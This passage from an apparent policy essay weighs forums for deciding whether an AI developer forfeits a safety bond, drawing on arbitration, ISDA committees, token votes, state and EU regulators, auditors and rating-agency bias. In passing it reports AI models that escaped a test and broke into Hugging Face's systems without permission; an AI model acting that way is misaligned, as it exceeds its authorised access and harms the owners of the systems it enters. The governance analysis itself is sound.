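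Few losers seem to take the dispute further. Of the respondents, 52 per cent said that no adjudicated disputes had gone on to litigation or arbitration in the past year, and another 18 per cent said that fewer than one in twenty had. Some losers refuse to pay, and the winner then has to ask a court to enforce the decision. Nazzini and Godhe found 219 reported judgments on enforcement since October 2011, and judges enforced the decision in full in 77 per cent of them. When judges refused, it was usually because the adjudicator had lacked jurisdiction or had treated one side unfairly.

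These are good results for a procedure that allows so little time, but they may not carry over to a safety bond. The respondents' most common claims were worth between £125,000 and £500,000, and none gave a typical value above £50 million. At those sums the loser often saves money by accepting the decision, whereas a developer that has lost a billion dollars will almost certainly go on to arbitration. Many of the cases were also much simpler than deciding whether a model is autonomous. The most common type, which 63 per cent of respondents named, was the technical payment claim, or "smash and grab", which often depends on whether a notice arrived on time.

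The evidence on dispute boards is more partisan. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes them, has long maintained that well over 90 per cent of the disputes the boards hear go no further. *The Effectiveness of Dispute Boards* (Glover, 2025) reviews 50 years of research, but Glover was the foundation's president when he wrote it. Quinn Emanuel, a litigation law firm, reports that companies routinely delete the board from standard contracts, and that some people think boards only delay the real decision, since an arbitrator will consider everything afresh.

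Even if every case went on to arbitration, a quick provisional decision would still transfer the money in the meantime. Suppose a board finds 80 per cent of real breaches but also finds against 10 per cent of compliant developers that face a claim. Arbitrators then reverse 70 per cent of the board's wrong findings of breach and 10 per cent of its correct ones. After both stages, 72 per cent of developers in breach and 3 per cent of compliant developers facing a claim lose the bond. Deterrence depends on the gap between these two rates, which falls only from 70 percentage points to 69. But a compliant developer's expected loss if it faces a claim on a $1 billion bond falls from $100 million to $30 million, which could decide whether it agrees to post the bond.

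A standing board costs money even in years without disputes. Mondaq's *Dispute Boards* estimates that a three-person board on a $350 million project costs about $405,000, or 0.12 per cent of the project's value, while three arbitrators would charge about $453,000 to hear a single $20 million dispute. At the same percentage, a board for a $1 billion safety bond would cost about $1.2 million. AI specialists may well charge more than engineers, and the board would also need computing power for its tests. But its members would already know how the developer evaluates its models, and could give the advance rulings that OpenAI would have needed before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

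### Committees whose members have money at stake

Finance has a well-tested way of settling the same question for thousands of contracts at once. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Since 2009, committees convened under the rules of ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, have decided whether a default has occurred. A full committee was designed to have 15 voting members, ten from banks that deal in the swaps and five from investment firms. Most members are likely to gain or lose from the committee's decision.

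A committee needs 80 per cent of the votes, or 12 out of 15, to decide whether a default occurred. If neither answer gets that many, the question goes to three outside reviewers, normally experienced lawyers. Two of the three can settle it if the committee was closely divided, but if more than 60 per cent of the members favoured one answer, all three reviewers must agree to choose the other. The committees publish how each member voted.

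Greece was their most visible test. In early 2012 it was arranging to exchange its bonds for new ones worth far less, while the European Central Bank had exchanged its own holdings on terms that spared it the loss. On 1 March the committee unanimously decided that no default had yet occurred, and many investors protested that credit default swaps were worthless if they didn't pay out then. Eight days later Greece invoked clauses that forced unwilling bondholders to accept the exchange, and the committee unanimously decided that this was a default. Sellers of protection paid out about $2.5 billion. Both decisions fit the contracts, which covered forced losses but not voluntary ones. The unanimity is also some evidence against self-interested voting, because it's unlikely that all 15 firms were on the same side of the market.

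A committee can't do much about someone who arranges the triggering event. In 2018 the housebuilder Hovnanian accepted cheap financing from GSO, an investment firm that had bought swaps on its debt. In return it agreed to miss an interest payment of about $1 million on bonds that its own subsidiary held. Hovnanian could easily afford the payment, but missing it would have triggered the swaps. A fund that stood to lose money on the swaps sued, the parties settled, and Hovnanian paid before the grace period ran out. A bond that pays on a technical default invites similar deals if anyone besides the developer can profit from forfeiture.

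A similar committee for AI might have members from developers, insurers and safety organisations. Suppose it needs 12 of 15 votes to find that a model had long-range autonomy, and each member independently answers correctly 80 per cent of the time. The committee would then recognise an autonomous model only about 65 per cent of the time, though it would almost never find autonomy in a model that lacked it. If four members always voted no, it could never reach 12 votes. Developers on the committee would have a motive to vote no even if they had no stake in the bond in question, because a broad reading of "autonomy" would also apply to their own models. ISDA's outside reviewers prevent four members from blocking an answer, and an AI committee would need a similar safeguard.

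Some prediction markets go further and leave disputes to anyone who buys a vote. On Polymarket, where people bet on future events, someone proposes the result afterwards and puts up a small deposit. If others dispute that result, the question can go to the holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote in proportion to their holdings. Holders who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't lose a little of what they have staked.

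In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news organisations called a suit. Trading had by then exceeded $200 million, counting the same money each time it changed hands. The token holders who voted on the result decided that he had not worn a suit. Losing traders complained that the rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, which they thought existed, and that large token holders could bet on the market and then vote on the result.

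Whether or not anybody voted corruptly, a developer with a large bond at stake could have reason to buy the vote. A token vote is safe from purchase only if buying control of it costs more than the buyer would gain. All UMA tokens together were worth roughly $100 million at the time, so a developer could rationally spend that whole amount to save a $1 billion bond. UMA also rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, which can encourage them to vote against their own judgment. A voter who had read all the test logs and thought GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, but expected everyone else to go by OpenAI's announcement, would earn more by voting with them.

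### Long-range autonomy in each forum

The table gives rough estimates for the single question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, with $1 billion at stake.

| Forum | Time | Cost | Expertise | Publicity | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | A year or more | Millions, mostly for lawyers | Mainly through witnesses | Private unless agreed otherwise | High, with narrow review |
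| Expert determination | 1 to 3 months | Fees and testing | Direct | Private unless agreed otherwise | High if the expert answers the right question |
| Standing board | Up to 84 days | About $1 million or more, even without a dispute | Direct, and familiar with the developer | Private unless agreed otherwise | Binding until arbitration |
| UK-style adjudication | 4 to 11 weeks | Low | Depends on the appointment | Private unless someone goes to court | Binding until a court or arbitrator decides |
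| ISDA-style committee | Days to weeks | Low, as members' employers pay | Mixed | Votes published | High |
| Token-holder vote | Days | Very low | None required | Public | High |

The two forums that reach a final answer fastest, committees and token holders, are poorly suited to this question. ISDA's committees work well because a default usually leaves a public record, such as a missed payment or a government's announcement, and the members only have to match it to a definition. The evidence on autonomy had to come from OpenAI's logs and from tests that nobody had yet run. A committee of busy executives would have had little evidence beyond the system card, and token holders would have had even less.

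A one-off panel of experts or a standing board could have run those tests. The standing board has the advantage that it could have agreed a test with OpenAI before the model existed, when neither side knew which test would suit it. By February 2026 OpenAI knew how the model scored on TerminalBench and its critics knew what they wanted to prove, so each side would have argued for the test it expected to support its case. A board appointed a year earlier could still have chosen a bad test, because autonomy is hard to measure and three specialists who settle on a method together may share a blind spot. That is a reason to let arbitrators hear other experts before the decision becomes final.

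## Could a regulator, a licensed verifier or an industry body decide?

A public authority can rule on a developer's conduct without the developer's consent, whereas a standing board can do so only if the developer agreed to appoint it. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine them under the EU's AI Act. A bond could use such an authority's decision as its trigger, which would save the beneficiary the cost of an investigation. But the beneficiary would then depend on the authority to open a case and to decide the question that determines forfeiture.

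### California's Attorney General

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

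Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, so using a model for a month without a promised safeguard could count as one violation or thirty. In the first example, with no waiver, a penalty of about $794 million was needed to outweigh a gain of $300 million. The Attorney General would have to allege about 794 violations to seek that much.

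The finding would be far more useful than the penalty for deciding whether a bond is forfeited. To win, the Attorney General would have to show that the developer failed to comply with its own framework, which is almost exactly what the beneficiary of a conduct trigger has to prove.

However, the beneficiary can't make the Attorney General sue. The Midas Project could complain publicly about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it had no right to take OpenAI to court under SB 53, and a public trust wouldn't have one either. In early December 2026, ten months after that complaint, a search of news coverage found no case that the Attorney General had brought against a developer for breaking its framework. This doesn't mean that the office cleared OpenAI, since prosecutors seldom announce investigations or explain why they ended them. If forfeiting a bond required a court judgment, the developer would keep its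 money as long as the office didn't sue, whatever the reason.

Private plaintiffs can sue under other laws. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs allege a violation of California's computer fraud statute and cite SB 53 to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence. If they won, the court would have found unlawful access to computers, but it might never consider what OpenAI's framework required, so the beneficiary of a bond would still have to prove that.

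Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues explain the thinking behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026). The state trusts companies to design their own risk management frameworks, because companies have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what companies tell them. They write that California must still decide how detailed these frameworks should be. For a bond, this may matter more than the size of the penalty, because a company that can be sued for breaking a framework it wrote itself has good reason to keep it vague.

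The developer can also change the framework. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so the version on its website may be up to a month out of date. A developer accused of breaking a promise could reply that it had already dropped it. A bond can rule out this defense by attaching the text in force at signing, but the Attorney General and the bond's panel might then enforce different versions.

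New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It leaves lawsuits to the state's Attorney General, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Having several states able to act makes it more likely that one will. But Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws, and if it did, a bond that depended on a judgment under one of them could never be forfeited. The bond's terms would need to name another adjudicator for that case.

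### The European Commission

The Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, have independent experts test the model, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is more than the imagined bond.

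The Commission imposes these fines for breaches of the Act, and a developer that breaks its safety framework doesn't necessarily breach the Act. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They can show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which calls for a safety framework, or by other means. A developer could therefore abandon a promised test and still persuade the Commission that it had dealt with the risk. A bond that depends on a fine should state whether any fine for breaching Article 55 is enough or whether the Commission must have found that the developer departed from its framework.

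The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model. A bond could use that as a second trigger, since a refusal is far easier to prove than a failure to mitigate a risk.

A developer might argue that the Act doesn't cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. One of the two models that broke in was unreleased, so the argument is strongest for that model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the argument would depend on whether OpenAI ran the test before or after the release.

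The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the escape probably doesn't count as such testing, even though the models reached a real company's systems. The Act defines it as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody planned the escape. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. It could argue that a provider has to deal with those risks by the time it sells the model, even if the Act didn't apply on the day of the test. That argument fails if the developer never releases the model. A promise to halt training concerns what happens before release, so a bond that backs one shouldn't rely on the Commission alone.

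The Commission also chooses its own cases. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it, and a panel of scientific experts can send it an alert, but a public trust couldn't require it to decide.

The European Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives some idea of the likely delay. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, a fine that US Vice President J. D. Vance attacked before it was announced. Appeals can take far longer. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and the EU's highest court confirmed that the fine could not stand only in 2024, long after a three-year bond would have expired.

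### California's licensed verifiers

A state-approved auditor could be quicker, because the parties to a bond can hire it themselves. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 concerns the registration of AI auditors, and the other bill concerns a more select group called independent verification organisations. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes these as auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI systems' risks and choosing how to measure them.

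Under SB 813, an AI auditor examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. Since SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks, this should include checking whether OpenAI had the safeguards its framework called for, but it might not include assessing whether the model was dangerous. An earlier draft would have required auditors to assess whether a model met minimum requirements for safety and reliability, but legislators replaced that with the examination of internal controls. So a verifier would be better placed to certify that a developer ran a promised test than to judge whether the result was acceptable.

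Another dropped provision would have suited a bond well. In early drafts, private bodies would certify models and withdraw the certificate from any that fell short. The withdrawal would have been a dated event that a bank could pay on without understanding AI. In one draft, certification was a defence if the model later injured somebody, and in the next it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law contains neither the certificates nor the legal protection. Under that law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

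The independence rules are fairly demanding. The agency must consider whether a verifier operates and is managed independently of the company it assesses, and whether it keeps financial relationships from influencing its judgment. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, but no part of the payment may depend on the result. The ban on result-based payment also prevents the beneficiary from offering a verifier a share of any forfeited money. Ordinary fees and the hope of future work might still be enough to bias an auditor.

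A bank issuing a guarantee can't judge whether a verifier is independent, but official designation would solve this, because the trust could attach the agency's notice of designation to its demand. The agency must also create procedures for suspending verifiers, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading reports. A bond would therefore have to name a substitute and state whether a suspended verifier's earlier certificates still count.

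The scheme is voluntary and starts on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The agency then has until 1 January 2028 to develop its criteria, so there might be no designated verifier to name in a bond signed in 2027. The law also doesn't require verifiers to publish what they find about a developer. Their annual reports cover their own methods, governance and funding. But a bond can require the developer to hire a verifier and the verifier to send its report straight to the beneficiary and the bank.

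### What the White House accord leaves open

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September also relies on auditors. Duball gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document calls for internal controls, an internal team that checks whether they work, an external auditor and a board committee.

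The accord originally contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed in December. By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are any standards to audit against, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for them to finish.

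The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, so a company that aims to hold the meeting but doesn't hold it has not broken the commitment.

If an auditor reports a failure under the "morally binding" accord, the board committee is supposed to have it fixed, but the published commitments don't say how soon, what the auditor should do if the company disagrees, or whether the public will be told. Each company hires its own auditor, and two auditors could apply quite different standards. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Until then, the only outsider with any influence over compliance is an administration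 whose president has resisted new AI safety rules.

A bond could still use terms from the accord. The dates are easy to check, but a company can meet them by hiring an auditor and giving it no information. The accord's call for companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" is more useful. Hugging Face could have proved a breach of that promise from its own records, without OpenAI's logs. A trigger would have to replace "in unintended ways" with something clearer, such as "without the owner's permission", because the developer knows best what it intended. Even then, a careful developer could lose its money over an accident, so it would probably insist on a smaller sum.

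### An insurer that rivals own

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026) propose that frontier developers set up a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. The three argue that courts are too slow and inexpert to manage these risks, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation into what went wrong. Kvist and Dattani co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

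Letting an industry body decide is attractive because one member's carelessness costs the others money. Suppose six developers share equally in a pool that would lose $6 billion in a disaster, and one of them breaks a promise, raising the chance of that disaster from 1 per cent to 5 per cent. The pool's expected loss rises by $240 million, or $40 million for each member. If the breach is worth $300 million to the offender, it still profits, but the other five gain nothing. They also employ people who can understand the test logs, unlike a journalist or a charity.

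But $40 million is small compared with the members' other interests. If the insurer ruled that "halt further development" means a complete stop, every member with a similar promise might have to delay its own next model. A member that expected such a delay to cost it $100 million would rather absorb the $40 million and excuse the offender. If it instead expected to gain $100 million in sales while a competitor's model was off the market, it would vote to find a breach even on weak evidence.

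American nuclear power is the best-known example of companies policing one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants, and their mutual insurer takes its assessments into account. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argued that the utilities cooperated because another serious accident anywhere could have ruined them all. He also described the limits of self-policing at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management privately for years with little effect. In March 1987 the government regulator shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO sent the company's board a damning letter only after the shutdown, and the top executives soon left.

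Peer pressure did work at Peach Bottom, but only after a regulator had closed the plant. Unlike AI developers, most of the utilities in the 1980s also had local monopolies, so they gained little from another utility's embarrassment and had few reasons to hide technical details from each other.

Companies in other industries have used safety rulings to harm competitors. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee that interpreted the engineering society's code. He helped arrange an official-looking letter suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed it to customers. The US Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law. A mutual insurer that wrongly found a breach could face a similar lawsuit, and that risk might make it reluctant to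 find breaches even when they had occurred.

Using professional investigators who answer to a board with a minority of developers would reduce both dangers. Forfeited money should also stay out of the pool. If a $1 billion bond went into it, each of the six members would in effect own about $167 million, and the five that hadn't posted the bond would gain directly from a finding of breach.

Using the insurer's findings as a trigger could also spoil its reviews. INPO keeps its assessments confidential so that plant managers will talk openly about mistakes. AI engineers who knew that an admission could cost their employer a billion dollars would say much less. The insurer might do more good by requiring its members to post bonds and letting an outside panel decide whether a bond is forfeited.

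### Settlements that leave no finding

Each of these bodies could deal with a real breach without ever finding that one occurred. The times below are rough estimates.

| Body | Who can start a case | Likely time | How it can end without a public finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Only the Attorney General | Months to decide whether to sue, then possibly years | Settlement, or no case at all |
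| European Commission | The Commission | Two years or more, plus appeals | Commitments from the developer |
| Verifier under SB 813 | Whoever the bond allows | Weeks or months, probably from 2028 | The bond doesn't require publication |
| Auditor under the accord | The developer that hires it | No deadline | The report stays with the board |
| Mutual insurer | Depends on its rules | Unknown | Confidential review or a deal between members |

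American enforcement agencies often settle without requiring the defendant to admit anything. In 2011 Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve a $285 million settlement between Citigroup and the Securities and Exchange Commission over the sale of mortgage investments. The bank had neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and Rakoff objected that he couldn't tell whether the deal was fair without knowing what was true. An appeals court overturned his refusal in 2014, holding that "consent decrees are primarily about pragmatism".

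Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Digital Services Act has a similar procedure, which the Commission used when TikTok agreed to withdraw a rewards programme in 2024. That case took 105 days, compared with two years for the case in which the Commission fined X, and ended without a decision that TikTok had broken the law. The Commission may have been right to prefer a quick remedy, but a bond that required a finding of breach would not have been forfeited.

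Attaching a bond to the outcome would make such settlements more likely. Suppose the Attorney General has a 60 per cent chance of proving one violation of SB 53, which carries a maximum penalty of $1 million, and that a judgment would also forfeit a $1 billion bond. The developer's expected cost of going to trial is about $600 million, so it would willingly pay $50 million towards a public programme to settle without admitting anything. The Attorney General would have secured 50 times the maximum penalty, but the beneficiary would get nothing because the bond would not be forfeited.

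The bond's terms could instead count any settlement as a breach, but then an innocent developer couldn't settle a weak case to save legal fees without forfeiting the bond. A guilty developer would fight a $1 million lawsuit as hard as a $1 billion one, and an Attorney General with a limited budget might decide not to sue.

Under a better arrangement, a settlement or a set of binding commitments would trigger a hearing before the bond's own panel. The developer would agree at signing to give the panel every document it gave the public authority, and the bond's expiry date would be postponed for as long as the investigation and the hearing lasted. The developer could still settle with the Attorney General, but settling would no longer protect the bond from forfeiture.

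## Who pays the adjudicator, and does it bias the decision?

The developer is the obvious candidate to pay the panel, auditor or laboratory that decides whether it loses its bond, because it has the money and wants outsiders to trust its promise. In most industries, the company being examined pays its examiner. It usually chooses the examiner too, and can choose a different one the next year.

An auditor in that position has to weigh an honest finding today against the fees it may lose later. Let V be the profit from this client that the auditor expects to lose by reporting a breach. Let c be the chance that somebody exposes a false clearance, and L what exposure would cost the auditor, for instance its licence and its other clients. An auditor that cares only about money will clear a guilty developer if

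V > c × L

Suppose the auditor earns $2 million a year from the developer, and would keep the work for eight more years if it reported no breach but lose it at once if it reported one. Ignoring interest, the value of keeping the work, V, is $16 million. If lying carries a 10 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $60 million, the expected cost of lying is only $6 million. The auditor would have a financial reason to be honest only if the chance of exposure were above about 27 per cent.

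A large bond makes this bias worse. A developer about to lose $1 billion can afford to promise its auditor $100 million of future work, which is more than the auditor would lose if exposed. The developer may not have to promise anything, because auditors will have seen the last one that reported a breach lose work.

### Factories in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required these factories to hire private auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid their auditors, although the state had some safeguards against dishonest audits. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues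 heard that an audit report could cost as little as $200, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). That was much less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to the audit rule. About half of them, chosen at random, spent two years under a different system:

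- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

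Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the control group, whose auditors weren't expecting it. These auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The table covers all the pollutants.

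| | Plant hired the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within it | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Approximate share of violations missed | 65% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the pool paid them, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

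About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the control group, although a few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches the regulator's use of its powers, since it seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit but usually took severe action against one that was more than ten times over.

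Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to trend, when the bonus began. But the bonus began for all of those plants' auditors at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The four parts also depend on one another. Back-checks alone would still leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient, and auditors who weren't back-checked could accept higher pay without auditing more accurately.

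In the bond formula, f is 0.35 for an auditor that misses 65 per cent of violations and 0.86 for one that misses 14 per cent. With the earlier values for detection and the courts, and no waiver, replacing the first auditor with the second would raise the expected loss from breaking a promise backed by $1 billion from $189 million to $464 million. A developer that stood to gain $300 million by breaking the promise would therefore break it under the first auditor and keep it under the second.

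An AI auditor's error rates could be very different from a pollution auditor's. Pollution readings are also unusually easy to repeat. A second laboratory can rerun an AI test if it has the same model and questions, but a second opinion on whether a risk was "acceptable" can't show whether the first was correct.

### When rating agencies began to charge issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and give the safest bonds a rating of AAA. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. This was hard to sustain because investors who hadn't paid could use the ratings too. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* describes this problem as a major cause of lost profit. The agencies then started charging the companies that issued the bonds.

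Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P did too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, so it is hard to attribute to better information from issuers in general.

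However, Jiang and colleagues found that the average rise was only a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A bias of that size might not have let a developer that skipped a test outright keep its bond, but it could have decided a case as close as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The agencies had more discretion over collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pool loans and sell claims on them in layers, with the safest layer paid first. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared one agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The agency often rated more of a CDO as AAA than the model supported. A 2009 version of the study reported that 84 per cent of the adjustments were upward and the average adjustment added 12 percentage points to the AAA share. In the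 fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the adjustments raised the AAA share from 43 to 69 per cent.

Differences in managers' experience or in protections such as insurance didn't explain the adjustments, and the CDOs that received the largest ones later suffered the worst downgrades. All of this is consistent with the agency wanting to please issuers, but the study had no comparison group of CDOs that investors had paid the agency to rate, so it doesn't prove that fees were the cause. Even so, a bond that lets the adjudicator depart from the agreed test should require it to publish the original result and its reasons for departing from it.

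### Shopping for a favourable answer

A developer can also get a biased result from honest auditors by asking several of them and using only the answer it likes. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer can have all three test the model privately, it has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass.

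Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, modelled this practice, known as rating shopping. The issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to buy it, and never buys a bad one, so the agency earns its rating fee only for good news. The agency gives every investment a good rating if

φ > e × p × ρ

where φ is that fee, e is how often the agency's private assessment is correct, p is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the future profit that the agency loses if investors find out that it lied. With e at 0.9, p at 0.2 and ρ at $50 million, it would take a fee above $9 million to make the agency lie. A dangerous AI model may be much less likely than a bad loan to fail in public. If p were 0.02, any fee above $900,000 would be enough.

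In this model, competition reduces what an agency can gain by lying, but it also gives the issuer more ratings to choose from, so two agencies can leave investors worse off than one. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that layers of real CDOs rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and called this suggestive evidence of ratings shopping.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they see the rating, and that every rating be made public. A bond could easily adopt both rules. The redrafted xAI clause already names one laboratory in advance, but it would also need to prohibit private trial runs and require publication of failed tests. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that an agency has less reason to work carefully if it receives its fee whatever it reports; in Gujarat, the flat fee was combined with back-checks.

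### The case for reputation

Rating agencies have long argued that selling good ratings would be against their own interests, because nobody would buy a rating that investors didn't believe. *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2004) tested this with about 2,000 rating changes and matching bond prices. If agencies were protecting their clients, investors should have been able to anticipate downgrades, especially for the most important clients. Covitz and Harrison found no important influence of this kind and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations. More recent research at Penn State, described in Smeal Magazine's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?*, also supports the reputation defence. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed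 in 2008, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often.

This evidence is largely consistent with the studies of bias. Ordinary companies borrow repeatedly and some default every year, so an agency that rates them too highly will eventually have a publicly bad record. CDOs backed by risky mortgages were new, and they failed together after agencies had collected fees for years. An AI auditor is more like an agency rating those CDOs. It has a short record, it judges only a few models a year, and a model it wrongly clears may never cause visible harm. Both c and L are therefore likely to be low.

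Changing who pays does not remove the conflict either. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, gets most of its revenue from institutional investors. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* found that it rated companies more generously when more of its clients held their bonds, and was slower to downgrade them. Investors often want high ratings on bonds they already own, and rules that limit them to safe bonds give them another reason to want this. Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest, which such investors would like to buy. The bias may be weaker when a company's investors are more sophisticated. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants favoured their clients' positions less in that case.

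If the beneficiary of a safety bond paid the adjudicator, the adjudicator could be biased toward or against forfeiture. A trust that kept the forfeited money would prefer an auditor that found many breaches, which would raise the chance of false forfeiture, but a trust that wanted to avoid conflict with the developer would prefer an auditor that found none.

After the financial crisis, Congress came close to stopping issuers from choosing their rating agencies. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board that would assign an agency to rate each new CDO or similar product. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and to set up an assignment system only if it found no better alternative. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following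 May, but did not adopt an assignment system. Opponents had argued that assigned agencies would have less reason to improve their methods and that investors might mistake an assignment for a government endorsement. Coffee (2010), a law professor at Columbia, thought that piecemeal measures couldn't remove the conflict.

Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. The parties to a bond can write random assignment into their contract without a legislature or regulator. The main difficulty is that a developer with a choice of bonds may prefer one that lets it pick the auditor.

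### Jobs, access and Boeing

An adjudicator who receives no fee from the developer may still want a job there. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit analysts who went to work for a company they rated had been too generous to it shortly before they moved. But Elisabeth Kempf found in 2020 that analysts whom investment banks later hired had been more accurate than their colleagues, perhaps because accuracy is a good way to impress an employer. So the prospect of a job doesn't always lead to leniency, and it is most worrying when the analyst is judging the company that might make the offer.

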